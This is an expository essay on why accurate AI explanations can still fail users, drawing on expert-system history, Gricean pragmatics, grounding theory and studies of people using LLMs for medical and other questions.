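# Interactional Sensitivity in Explanations: Why Correct Answers Can Fail the People Who Ask

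## How explaining works in conversation

An explanation is an attempt to make something understandable to someone else. In conversation, it unfolds as the two parties take turns speaking or writing, and the recipient can interrupt, ask again or show confusion. Interactional sensitivity is the degree to which an explainer appropriately adapts the explanation to the recipient's understanding, emotional state and earlier exchanges. The idea has become pressing in research on conversational AI because people now ask chat systems for explanations of all kinds, and an explanation can be entirely true and still leave them confused or unable to act.

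The phrase comes from *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026), a position paper that describes Margaret, a 72-year-old who lives independently and uses an AI medication app that her daughter helped set up after a hospital stay. One evening the app flags an unusual pattern for her to discuss with her doctor. Margaret asks, "What did I say that worried you?" The app lists fatigue on five of the last seven days, an average blood pressure of 142/91 over two weeks and a medication adherence score of 61%, each marked as above or below a threshold. She reads the message twice, puts her phone down and does not bring it up at her next appointment.

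Margaret is a composite character, and nobody observed this exchange. Mathur and Desai call their paper a "provocation" and build its scenarios from earlier studies, in this case of how older adults respond to AI explanations. The story therefore cannot show how often such failures occur or settle what caused Margaret's silence. Older adults often underreport health concerns anyway, and Mathur and Desai concede that the technical wording may have caused some of her confusion. Their main complaint is that the app delivered everything in one turn and did not use its weeks of conversation with Margaret to shape the reply. They call the explanation "interactionally insensitive".

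The explainer, here the app, gives the explanation, and the user receives it. The thing explained can be a subject, such as what high blood pressure does to the body or how to solve an equation, or the system's own output, such as the app's decision to raise a flag. An explanation of a subject is accurate if its statements are true. An explanation of an output must also be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. Margaret asked about an output, but she probably wanted to know whether something was wrong with her, which is a question about a subject. In conversation, people move between the two kinds of question without saying so.

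### How explanation became a finished product

Expert systems, the advice-giving programs of the 1970s and 1980s, applied rules that their builders had collected from human specialists. The best-known early example is MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections. Because its medical judgement was stored as rules, it could explain itself by printing them in English. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how this worked in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY, and the program would display the rule it was testing. It had already established three properties of the organism, and if the infection came from outside the hospital, there was strong evidence, weighted at 0.8, that the organism belonged to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displayed the goal one level up, identifying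 the organism. The command HOW worked in the opposite direction, displaying the rules or answers behind an established fact.

MYCIN did allow follow-up questions of a fixed kind. Each WHY moved the explanation one step up the chain of goals, regardless of what the physician had not understood.

In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) observed that a trace of a rule-based program's deductions followed the layout of the rule base, repeated itself, often came at the wrong level of detail and ignored what the user already knew. It helped few people besides the engineer debugging the rules. Gilbert traced these faults to the assumption that the user asks once and the system answers once. Explanation then becomes "a one-shot, all or nothing response to a single stimulus", and has to be perfect at the first attempt. Some researchers hoped to manage this with models that sorted users into types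 such as novice and expert. Gilbert doubted that this could go far, because ordinary exchanges with a computer provide too little data to distinguish more than a few crude types.

Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, objected that the expert systems of the day could not clarify an explanation that a user had misunderstood, elaborate on it or handle a follow-up question in context. Their program recorded the purpose of each explanation and the strategy behind it, and used the user's reaction to plan the next one. *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris's final report on a research programme that developed this approach, gives the example of an adviser for Lisp programmers. The adviser recommends replacing one command, setq, with another, setf. Asked why, it states that the change makes the program easier to maintain. The user asks why again. MYCIN would have treated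 this as a question about why maintainability should be improved at all, but most people would mean that they do not see how this particular replacement helps. The Lisp adviser uses its record of the previous message to answer the likelier question, explaining that setf works in more cases than setq. When the user later responds to a definition with only "Huh?", the program gives examples instead of repeating the definition. Vague questions are hard for a program to interpret, so Moore and Swartout also proposed, in *Pointing*, an interface that let users point at the part of an explanation they wanted clarified.

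*Generating Interactive Explanations* (Cawsey, 1991) describes EDGE, a system that explained electronic circuits, allowed interruptions and adapted each explanation as it went. EDGE first estimated users' knowledge from their stated expertise. It could ask whether they knew a concept before relying on it, and it used their responses to revise the estimate and plan the rest of the explanation. In a review of *Explanation and Interaction*, Cawsey's 1992 book on the system, Carberry noted that EDGE was limited by its menu-based input and simple text templates. Carberry also reported that Cawsey had collected transcripts of people explaining circuits with and without interaction, and that the content was markedly similar. If that holds generally, dialogue affects what explainers tell people less than it affects how they check understanding and adjust.

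By this time, researchers explicitly distinguished true explanations from fitting ones. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) listed fidelity to the system's reasoning, responsiveness and "sensitivity" as separate requirements. Responsiveness was the ability to answer follow-up questions or offer an alternative explanation. Sensitivity meant that the user's knowledge and goals, the problem at hand and the previous dialogue should all influence the explanation. Only emotional state is missing from their definition. For the most part, researchers did not test whether these systems helped people. In a review of Moore's 1995 book, *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, Cawsey remarked that Moore presumed adaptive explanations would be more effective without evaluating the system, and that most researchers in the field, herself included, shared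 this weakness.

Later systems used models trained on data, which contain no hand-written rules to print, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) devised methods that analyse a prediction after the model has made it. SHAP, a standard tool, assigns each input a number for how far it pushed a prediction up or down. These numbers and the model's average prediction add up to the prediction itself. For a model that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital, the explanation is a bar chart with entries such as "prior admissions = +0.78". A program can turn that entry into a sentence saying that past hospital visits were the strongest factor. The sentence is easier to read, but it is still a single message that the user has no way to respond to.

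The old objections apply to these charts almost unchanged. According to *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), showing them directly to clinicians is known to cause friction, and critics argue that the methods suit model developers better than clinicians. Gilbert had made much the same point about the engineers who found rule traces useful.

Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models behind current chat assistants, let users ask about a subject or the system's output in their own words, removing the obstacle that confined EDGE to menus. Conversation has also returned to XAI through systems such as TalkToModel, which translates a user's question into an analysis of a model. Yet *Explanation Navigator* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to whether users misunderstand an explanation and whether the conversation can detect and correct the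 misunderstanding. Mathur and Desai similarly object that much of this work treats conversation as a delivery mechanism. A chat window can still produce a single-turn explanation, which arrives in one message with no check on how the user understood it. It can also produce a context-blind explanation, which would be the same whoever asked and whatever they had said before. Margaret's app gave a single-turn explanation that was nearly context-blind, since it used her own figures but could have sent a cardiologist a reply in exactly the same form.

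### Explaining as joint work

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, give the fullest account of what is wrong with treating an explanation as a finished product. They argue that this view rests on four assumptions: that the thing to be explained exists independently of the conversation, that making information available is enough, that understanding follows, and that understanding enables the user to act. In Margaret's case, the information was available but understanding did not follow.

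Rohlfing and colleagues argue that tailoring the message to a profile of the user does not repair the chain. A system can fill in a profile (role, expertise, personality) before the conversation starts, but a person's understanding changes during it. The gap in the user's knowledge can change too, since clearing up one point may reveal another that they had not known to ask about. Rohlfing and colleagues therefore call the thing being explained a "moving target". The explainer and user have to work out together what needs explaining. The user gives cues, such as a question or a mistaken paraphrase, and the explainer adapts to them.

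The explainer's share of this work is monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means checking, turn by turn, what the user understands. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), which applies the framework to LLMs, describes using diagnostic questions to find gaps in the user's knowledge and verification questions to check whether a point has got across. Scaffolding means adjusting the amount and kind of help to what monitoring shows. The term comes from research on teaching, where it also implies that the helper gradually hands responsibility to the learner.

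Margaret's app might have begun with one sentence saying that her blood pressure had been too high for two weeks, and then asked whether she wanted to go through the details or have a short note to take to her doctor. The next message would have depended on her reply, since "Is that dangerous?" calls for a different response than "Which days?"

*Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) examined logs of everyday chats with LLMs and found that users engaged more constructively in conversations that contained scaffolded support. This held across all six kinds of task and after adjusting for the context of the conversation. The finding is an association, however, and users who engage actively may prompt the assistant to give more scaffolding.

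The view that explaining is joint work can be taken too far. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (2022), which presents a collection of explanation dialogues, attributes to Rohlfing and colleagues the claim that explanations can generally succeed only if both parties construct them together. Taken literally, this is too strong. People learn from manuals every day, and Rohlfing and colleagues themselves allow that a shallow explanation sometimes succeeds where an elaborate one fails. Gilbert also described a strategy he called "maximum presumption," in which the speaker assumes, without checking, that the listener knows everything necessary and relies on them to ask if they do not. This saves effort and works well enough between friends.

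Explaining works in conversation because the listener asks questions. Margaret did not, and she may be typical. Gilbert noted that people give explanations throughout the advice they offer each other, yet seldom seek them from computers, even in experiments where a hidden human played the computer's part. He suggested this was partly because users do not ask for what they do not expect to get. A system that waits for questions can thus treat a lost user as a satisfied one. Conversational adequacy is a more defensible standard than joint construction in every case. An explanation meets it if it lets this user, at this point in the conversation, understand or do what they needed, or makes it easy for them to say why it did not and get a better one.

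### Knowing that and knowing how

Monitoring requires some idea of what understanding the user should reach. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how" to do or decide something. Either can be shallow or deep. The paper illustrates this with a short computer program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by repeating a few lines and subtracting one from a counter each time.

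| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The program prints the song and repeats its lines while the counter is above zero. | The repeated lines alter the same counter that decides whether they run again, and one verse will wrongly read "1 bottles". |
| Enabledness | The user can make the song start at 77. | The user can restructure the program to correct "1 bottles". |

Comprehension and enabledness usually grow together, since complex actions require some comprehension, but one can grow without the other. A learner of English may form the present progressive correctly without knowing when to use it. More depth is not always better, and Buschmeier and colleagues point out that a long explanation can be unnecessary or even annoying when a single fact or action would do.

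Margaret needed very little comprehension of blood pressure. Shallow enabledness would have been enough, which here meant knowing to tell her doctor that her readings had been high and that she had been missing doses. The app gave her information a clinician could have used to make a judgement, but it didn't indicate what she should do with it. A quiz on the figures would not have detected this failure, because she could have repeated them all correctly and still said nothing at the appointment.

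### What the app failed to respond to

Margaret's confusion is the most visible thing the app's reply did not allow for. She read the message twice, and nothing in the exchange was designed to detect this. Mathur and Desai give a clearer example, in which Kimi, an algebra student, receives the same explanation for the third time after making the same kind of error.

The reply also ignored her emotional state. Her question contained the word "worried" and she had recently been in hospital, but the reply was a row of figures labelled "elevated" and "below recommended baseline", with no indication of how serious they were.

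The history of the interaction, everything she and the app had exchanged over the previous weeks, could also have shown how she usually talked about her health and how much detail she could use. Drawing on history also carries a risk. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a traveller named David asks why an assistant recommended a destination, and it cites his earlier remarks about travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. This satisfies him, although he cannot tell whether those remarks influenced the recommendation.

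## What makes an accurate explanation inadequate

David was satisfied with an explanation that may not have been faithful, and Margaret could not use one that was entirely accurate. Calling an explanation good or bad hides such differences. Suppose a bank's statistical model rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks the bank's chat assistant why. Each row of the table defines one property of an explanation and gives a reply that has it. Every reply except the last lacks the property in the next row.

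| Property | Definition | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The statements in the explanation are true. | "Most of our applicants earn more than you." This is true, but the model gave income almost no weight. |
| Faithfulness | The explanation reports what actually produced the output. | "A missed payment in March lowered your score." It did, but so did the size of the loan and two recent changes of address. |
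| Completeness | The explanation covers all the causes. | A list of all forty inputs and their weights, in the bank's internal codes. |
| Readability | The intended audience can follow the wording. | A clear leaflet on how the bank scores applications, identical for every applicant. |
| Personalisation | The explanation uses facts about this user. | A plain summary of her record, starting with the missed payment. She has just told the assistant that the bank recorded it by mistake and asked how to correct it. |
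| Conversational adequacy | The explanation lets this user, at this point in the conversation, understand or do what they needed, or makes it easy to say why not and get a better one. | Directions for disputing the record, and a sentence on whether the bank will then look at her application again. |

The last reply is incomplete because it omits the loan's size and the changes of address. The properties therefore do not form a hierarchy in which each includes those below it.

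Even an explanation's faithfulness depends partly on who is reading. Many XAI methods fit a simple model to a complex one around a single decision. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare these approximations to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well until they need high precision at very large or very small scales. An expert who knows where an approximation breaks down can use it safely. A lay reader may take it as a description of the whole system and be misled, even though it describes the one decision correctly.

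Complete explanations can also take more effort to understand. In an experiment described in Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and in how many of the underlying causes they covered. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave participants the most accurate understanding of how the recommender worked, but took the most effort relative to their benefit. Complete explanations with some errors improved understanding more than correct but incomplete ones, though they reduced trust. Participants liked the correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to be correct and complete without overwhelming the user, which is hard to do in a single message.

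### A working definition of adequacy

Mathur and Desai want researchers to judge explanations by their "appropriateness" as well as their accuracy, but leave open how to define it. The table gives a working definition of conversational adequacy, and the loan case shows why that definition mentions the user, the moment, the purpose and the chance of repair.

The list of forty weights might be the right reply to a loan officer at the same bank who asked why the model rejected the application. Timing also matters. A summary that opened with the missed payment would have served the applicant well before she mentioned the bank's mistake, but afterwards the same summary, though still true, would not address what she has said. Her purpose matters too. She wants to correct a record, whereas a journalist investigating the bank might want to know whether the model penalises people who move house often.

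The definition includes repair, which means noticing and fixing a failure of understanding, because no explainer guesses right every time. A reply that fails at first can still be adequate if the user can easily show where it went wrong and get a better one. This makes the standard achievable, but it also lets a designer put a text box under even a poor explanation and call the result adequate because the user can type a question. Whether a text box is enough depends on how well users can say what went wrong, and the evidence on this is discouraging.

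### What listeners expect of an answer

The distinction between a true answer and a fitting one owes much to the philosopher Paul Grice, who wanted to explain how people convey more than their words literally mean. In *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), he proposed that speakers generally follow a cooperative principle, under which each contributes what the exchange requires "at the stage at which it occurs". He sorted more specific expectations, called maxims, into four groups. Quality means saying only what one believes and has evidence for. Quantity means giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Relation means being relevant, and manner means being clear, brief and orderly.

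Grice illustrated the maxim of relation with someone mixing ingredients for a cake, who does not expect a helper to hand over an oven cloth, though the cloth will be welcome later. Relevance therefore depends on the stage of an activity as well as the topic. Grice also considered giving truthfulness a special status, since the other maxims seem to matter only once a speaker is being truthful, but truth satisfies only one of his four groups of maxims.

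The psychologist Denis Hilton applied the maxims to explanations of why things happen. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) separates finding the cause of an event from using that finding to answer somebody's question. Every "why" question contains an unspoken "rather than". "Why did the United States drop an atomic bomb on Japan?" could mean why it did not rely on conventional weapons, or why it bombed Japan in 1945 but not North Korea in 1951, and each meaning needs a different answer.

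Hilton's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded soon after its launch in 1986. Suppose someone who knows nothing about rockets asks why it exploded and is told that the launch took place in cold weather. The answer is true, but it breaks the maxim of relation for this listener, who cannot see what the weather has to do with an explosion. They would first need to know that rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets and that rubber loses its flexibility in the cold. For someone who already knows about the weather, the same answer is relevant but uninformative, so it breaks the maxim of quantity. That listener would learn more from an account of how the seals behaved. Calling the seals "O-rings" without explaining the term would also break the maxim of manner for a newcomer.

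Hilton reports experiments, unpublished at the time, which suggest that people separate truth from relevance when they judge explanations. Participants read about a watch that broke when a hammer struck it. Some also learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test. The hammer still broke the watch, but a fault in the glass now seemed the better explanation, since sound watches survive the test. Participants who knew about the test rated the hammer explanation as less informative, less relevant and less good, yet believed it just as firmly. In another case, a factory worker blamed his employer for his lung cancer. But when participants learned that he smoked heavily and that cancer ran in his family, they also became less inclined to believe his explanation. The experiments collected ratings and did not test what participants had understood.

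The two qualities can conflict. "Something about the booster rocket" is more likely to be true than a precise account of a failed seal, because it rules out less. An explainer who cared only about avoiding error would therefore tend to be vague. Hilton found that *New York Times* reporters instead made their explanations of the disaster steadily more specific, accepting a greater risk of being wrong.

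Miller's review brought these ideas into XAI. After surveying more than 250 social science publications, he concluded that people rarely want every cause of an event. They expect the explainer to choose one or two, partly based on what the listener does not yet know. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone they believed knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. Participants chose the causes that their listener seemed to be missing.

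Halpern and Pearl give this idea a mathematical form, which Miller also describes. They represent a listener's knowledge as the set of situations the listener considers possible, and define an explanation as a fact that rules out enough of them to make the cause of an event clear. Whether a true statement counts as an explanation therefore depends on what the listener already knows. Suppose a lamp will not light, and the listener thinks that either the bulb has blown or someone has pulled out the plug. "The plug is out" rules out the first possibility. If the listener has already seen the plug on the floor, the same sentence rules out nothing, so it is not an explanation.

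None of this shows a designer how to work out what a particular user will find relevant. Grice found the question of how relevance shifts during a conversation "exceedingly difficult" and postponed it. Later work has made parts of the theory more exact. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, treat explanations as answers to questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and use this to derive several familiar virtues of good explanations. Applying any such theory still requires knowing what the listener believes, which in practice an explainer has to find out or guess.

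### The argument and its missing premise

These ideas support a general argument against explanations that are both single-turn and context-blind:

1. Whether someone understands an explanation depends on their state, meaning what they know, what they want to do and how they feel.
2. This state differs between people and changes during a conversation.
3. A single-turn, context-blind explanation cannot respond to this state.
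4. Such an explanation will therefore fail some users, however accurate it is.

The theory supports the first premise for knowledge and purpose, but the experiments behind it are less direct. Slugoski and colleagues showed that explainers adapt to their listeners, not that listeners understand more as a result, and none of the experiments dealt with emotion. The second premise is hard to dispute. Kimi, the algebra student in Mathur and Desai's scenario, was misreading which term to isolate, so the explanation that might have helped on her first attempt was no use on her third. A listener's state also changes over longer periods. Miller points out that people who use a system regularly learn to predict it, so an explanation attached to every decision gradually becomes a distraction.

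The third premise is nearly true by definition, but only because it combines two faults that can occur separately. For example, a doctor's letter to a patient they have treated for twenty years is a single-turn explanation, but the doctor can still write it with that patient's worries and vocabulary in mind.

The conclusion does not quite follow from these premises, because an explanation that cannot adapt might still suit everyone who receives it. The argument also needs the premise that users differ, in ways that matter for the purpose at hand, too much for one text to suit them all.

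Conversational adequacy is one aim among several, and speed sometimes outweighs it. The emergency alert "Flood water will reach the town within the hour. Leave now by the north road" is a single message that takes almost no account of who is reading it. It is still a good message, because nearly everyone who receives it needs to do the same thing and needs very little prior knowledge to understand it. It will fail a resident who has no car, but the authorities accept that failure because there is no time for a conversation with each household. With a loan refusal or a medical result, users differ far more in what they know and need, and there is usually time for a second message.

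### Letting readers find what they need

An obvious objection is that a single text can serve many different readers if it is complete enough. Readers skim what they know, slow down where they are lost and skip what does not concern them. Good textbooks work this way, although their authors never meet the readers. The experiment by Kulesza and colleagues partly supports the objection, since participants learned more from explanations that covered all the causes.

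A textbook succeeds partly because the reader does work that a tutor would otherwise do. The author chooses an audience, assumes a starting point and provides an index, worked examples and exercises. The student decides what to reread and uses the exercises to check whether they have understood a chapter. This works well for a motivated student with enough time and the right book, but badly for someone who doesn't know which part they have misunderstood. An index helps only those who know what to look up, so a student like Kimi could keep rereading the wrong page of an excellent algebra textbook.

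Extra material can also distort what readers take from the important parts. Grice suspected that too much information misleads because listeners assume the speaker had a reason for including it. Miller describes a supporting study by Tetlock and Boettger, in which participants predicted a student's grades after learning that he studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they also received irrelevant details about him, their predictions became less extreme in both cases. In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the information had been selected at random, and the effect disappeared. People had treated the details as relevant because they assumed somebody had chosen them.

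Margaret received three figures with no indication of which mattered most. A longer reply, with the normal range for each figure and a paragraph on the causes of fatigue, would have been more complete but would have given her more to sort through. Completeness helps readers who can pick out what matters, but people who ask for an explanation often can't.

### Letting users ask again

A chat assistant has an advantage over a textbook because the user can reply. If the first explanation doesn't help, the user can say so, and the assistant will try again. On this view, a single-turn explanation does little harm.

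Bean, Payne and colleagues put people in roughly this position in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised study with a preregistered analysis plan, later published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to act out and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Participants used one of three LLMs or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

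When given the scenarios directly by the researchers, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The gap was smaller for the choice of care, which the models alone got right 56.3% of the time and people using them got right less than 44.2% of the time.

Part of the loss happened before the model had mentioned a relevant condition. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's opening message left out relevant information. One participant, acting out a case of gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant accepted this. The rest of the loss came after a relevant condition had appeared. GPT-4o, one of the three models, mentioned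 one in 65.7% of its conversations, so users often had the right answer on their screens and then gave a different one. By these figures, about 29 points of the 60-point drop occurred before a relevant condition appeared and about 31 points afterwards. This division is rough because 94.9% is an average across the three models and 34.5% is an upper limit for all the groups.

Users and replies both contributed to each half of the problem. An incomplete description leads to a wrong answer only if nobody asks about the gaps, and a doctor who heard about stomach pains would ask where they were. When a reply suggested several conditions, users had to judge which ones fitted. The participants were also acting, and people in real pain might describe it more fully.

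In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a study of multiple-choice questions, more of the failures came before the person had been given a correct answer. The study took 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard benchmark and compared models answering alone with people answering after chatting to a model. In more than 300 conversations, the person ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the person still chose another. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Most of these users had not copied out the question, and they often asked a related question of their own that left out something critical.

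Talking to the model was still useful on balance. Participants who first tried a question alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the model's help, and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones know much more. But lack of knowledge was not what held people back in the medical study, since the models alone already found a relevant condition in nearly every case. A newer model would close the gap mainly by asking better questions and giving answers that are easier to act on.

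Real conversations about health have similar problems. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of a large collection of such chats, reports that users often repeat their questions and may leave out context without meaning to. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people in the United States brought their own health questions to two AI systems. The ordinary one rarely asked for context in its first reply, while the other asked for it in a column beside its answer. Participants preferred the second system and had longer conversations with it, averaging 4.51 turns against 3.69. More turns do not prove better understanding, but the result suggests that people will supply missing information when a system asks for it.

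Being able to ask again therefore protects only users who know that something is missing and can put it into words. The participant who settled on indigestion had no reason to think that another question was necessary.

### More than reading level

These explanations may fail mostly because they are too difficult. The reply Margaret received was technical, and a version for a twelve-year-old might have solved her problem. If so, interactional sensitivity would be the same as readability, and a designer could provide it by adding a button marked "simpler".

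The Challenger example counts against this. A child could read "The launch took place in cold weather", but it explains nothing to someone who does not know about the rubber seals. Nor do experts always want difficult text. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) gives the example of a professor who wants a simple definition of a term in their own field. A system that relied on a profile of the professor's expertise would make the definition too difficult. Conversely, the reply that failed Margaret could be adequate for her doctor, who might well prefer the three figures exactly as the app gave them and find a string of friendly checking questions tiresome.

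Reading level does matter, however, and Panigrahi and August tested whether models can control it. They first studied 16 people, mostly with backgrounds in science and engineering, who explored unfamiliar scientific topics using an ordinary chat interface and one with a slider for five levels of complexity. Thirteen participants appreciated the slider, and the same number found the ordinary chat inconsistent, with too much or too little detail or jargon. Seven typed out the level they wanted. Ten wanted clearer differences between the slider's levels.

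The researchers then gave five model set-ups 98 scientific questions, along with an expert's report on each. In a single prompt, they asked for five versions of the answer, written for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. They expected jargon, information and length to increase with each level. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words, information as the number of separate facts, and length as the number of characters. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each measure rose at all four steps.

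| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 46 | 33 | 87 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 43 | 100 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 24 | 99 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 32 | 98 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13 | 14 | 77 | 0 |

The models reliably wrote more for more advanced readers, but changed the vocabulary and content much less consistently. The pattern was the same with 459 questions. The models adapted more consistently when the five audiences were further apart, ranging from a child to an expert. With these audiences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking raised the jargon at every step for 80% of questions, though no model raised all three measures for more than 34%.

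The test is strict, so these figures look worse than they are. Five values in random order would rise at every step only 1 time in 120, so the best scores are far above chance. Most failures came at the upper levels, where even a human writer might struggle to say how an answer for a postdoctoral researcher should differ from one for a senior researcher. Every model used more jargon for the junior PhD student than for the college student on at least 88% of questions. The measures are also crude. A writer who explains a difficult term in plain words makes the text both longer and easier, and counting jargon with a word list doesn't show whether the text defines the terms.

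Panigrahi and August tested models released in 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even a perfect score would not solve the main problem, because the prompt named the audience. In a conversation, the system has to work out the right level from what the user writes and notice if it has guessed wrong.

### Adequacy and satisfaction

Even if adequacy depends on the user, defining it as whether people like an explanation would make the concept easy to measure but nearly worthless, as David's satisfaction with his travel assistant suggests.

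A system based directly on Hilton and Grice shows how the two can be confused. Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) built *iLLuMinaTE* to explain to students on online courses why a model predicted that they would pass or fail. The system passes the results of standard XAI methods to an LLM, with instructions drawn from theories of explanation. One set, based on Hilton, tells the LLM to choose causes the student does not already know. A further prompt uses Grice's maxims to turn the result into short, practical advice. In a study, 114 students preferred these explanations to the standard ones 89.52% of the time.

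The standard explanations also combined text with visuals, so this is strong evidence that people like advice written in this way. We can infer little from it about whether the system chose causes that were new to each student. The LLM receives the prediction, a description of the course and a record of the student's activity, none of which shows what the student already knows. It can write as if it had considered the student, but it lacks the information to do so.

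Adequacy differs from satisfaction because a user can be wrong about whether an explanation was adequate. By definition, an adequate explanation leaves the user understanding something or able to do something, and others can check whether it has. Miller draws here on the philosophers Michael Scriven and Douglas Walton. Scriven argued that a test of understanding should include new questions that require people to apply what they heard, because repeating it is not enough. Walton proposed ending an explanatory dialogue with such an examination, so that the explainer can check whether the person really understands. Few people would want to be examined after a casual question, but an explanation can be inadequate even if nobody tests the user. For example, the loan applicant might leave the chat happy and then send her dispute to the wrong office.

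A comforting falsehood is a harder case. Suppose Margaret's app had replied that her readings were nothing to worry about. She would have understood the reply and felt better. By the working definition the reply fails, because she needed to know to speak to her doctor, and it would have persuaded her not to.

But a false reply could also have led Margaret to do the right thing. If the app had said that her doctor was collecting blood pressure readings from all patients and wanted to see hers, she might have taken the figures to her appointment without any alarm. The definition counts an explanation as adequate if it lets the user understand or act, so this false reply would be adequate. Adding a clause to exclude it would blur the distinction between accuracy and adequacy. It is better to require accuracy separately, along with faithfulness when the user asks about an output. A lie that happens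 to produce a good result is then adequate but still unacceptable. The lie would also leave Margaret with a false idea of why the app had contacted her, which she would carry into the next conversation.

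## Common ground and signs of understanding

Conversations build on common ground, which is what the parties know and know that they share. If the app lied to Margaret, it would damage that common ground, because she would take her false belief to be something they had settled. A true explanation that she misreads does the same damage, because the app moves on as if they agreed, and each later message can add to the misunderstanding.

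### How a statement becomes shared

*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) rejected the idea, then common in linguistics and AI, that a speaker adds to common ground just by saying the right sentence at the right time. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob might hear "She's sleeping", think that Ann means Diane, or conclude that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann and Bob would then have different ideas of their common ground.

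In Clark and Schaefer's model, adding something to common ground, which they call grounding, takes two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker accepts that evidence. In one of their examples, from a collection of secretly recorded British conversations, a man asks how much time Norman gets off. His partner says "pardon", the man repeats the question, and the partner answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". If the partner had answered "about six hundred pounds a month", the man would have known that his partner had taken the question to be about pay. Once the man lets the actual answer stand, both can believe that the partner understood the question.

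Clark and Schaefer list five main kinds of evidence and rank them roughly from weakest to strongest. In the table's examples, a nurse has just told Margaret that her blood pressure has been too high for two weeks.

| Evidence | What the listener does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps listening without any sign of trouble | Margaret keeps looking at the nurse. |
| Relevant next contribution | Moves on to something that makes sense only if the message got across | "Should I ring the doctor?" |
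| Acknowledgement | Nods or says "uh huh" | "I see." |
| Demonstration | Shows what they took the speaker to mean | "So it was already up when my daughter visited." |
| Display | Repeats the speaker's words | "Too high for two weeks." |

This ranking suits telephone numbers, where repeating the digits is the best evidence that the listener has them right, better than it suits explanations. Clark and Schaefer themselves distinguish hearing the words correctly from understanding what the speaker meant. Repetition shows only the first, so a paraphrase is better evidence that someone has understood an explanation. A question such as "Should I ring the doctor?" also reveals more about the listener's understanding than "I see" does.

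How much evidence of understanding a speaker needs depends on what the conversation is for. The two parties aim to believe that the listener has understood "well enough for current purposes", which Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would make it useless. People who are gossiping need much less evidence. The parties can also set different criteria, as when a father keeps testing whether his five-year-old understands the rules of a game long after the boy thinks he understands them.

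The model seems to lead to an endless exchange, since the other person must also understand and accept every "uh huh". Clark and Schaefer answer that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before, until someone just carries on talking. The dialogue researcher Traum suggests a simpler solution, in which a reply that only responds to an earlier message needs no acknowledgement.

In speech, people ground small amounts at a time. In the British recordings, a new speaker took over after a median of 13 words. When someone spoke for 30 words or more, the listener acknowledged them after a median of nine. Speakers divide difficult material further. A woman giving a caller an address broke it into six pieces and paused after each for a "yes". When the caller missed the street number, the woman repeated only that piece, more slowly.

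### What typing does to grounding

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) extended the theory to other media. They described eight properties that a medium can have and predicted that people would use the grounding techniques that require the least effort from the pair. The table applies their list to a typed chat with an LLM.

| Property | Face to face | Typed chat with an LLM |
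|---|---|---|
| The parties share the same surroundings | Yes | No |
| They can see each other | Yes | No |
| They can hear each other | Yes | No |
| Each receives a message roughly as the other produces it | Yes | Partly, if the reply appears word by word |
| Both can send at once | Yes | No |
| Turns stay in order | Yes | Yes |
| The receiver can reread a message | No | Yes |
| The sender can revise a message before sending it | No | Yes |

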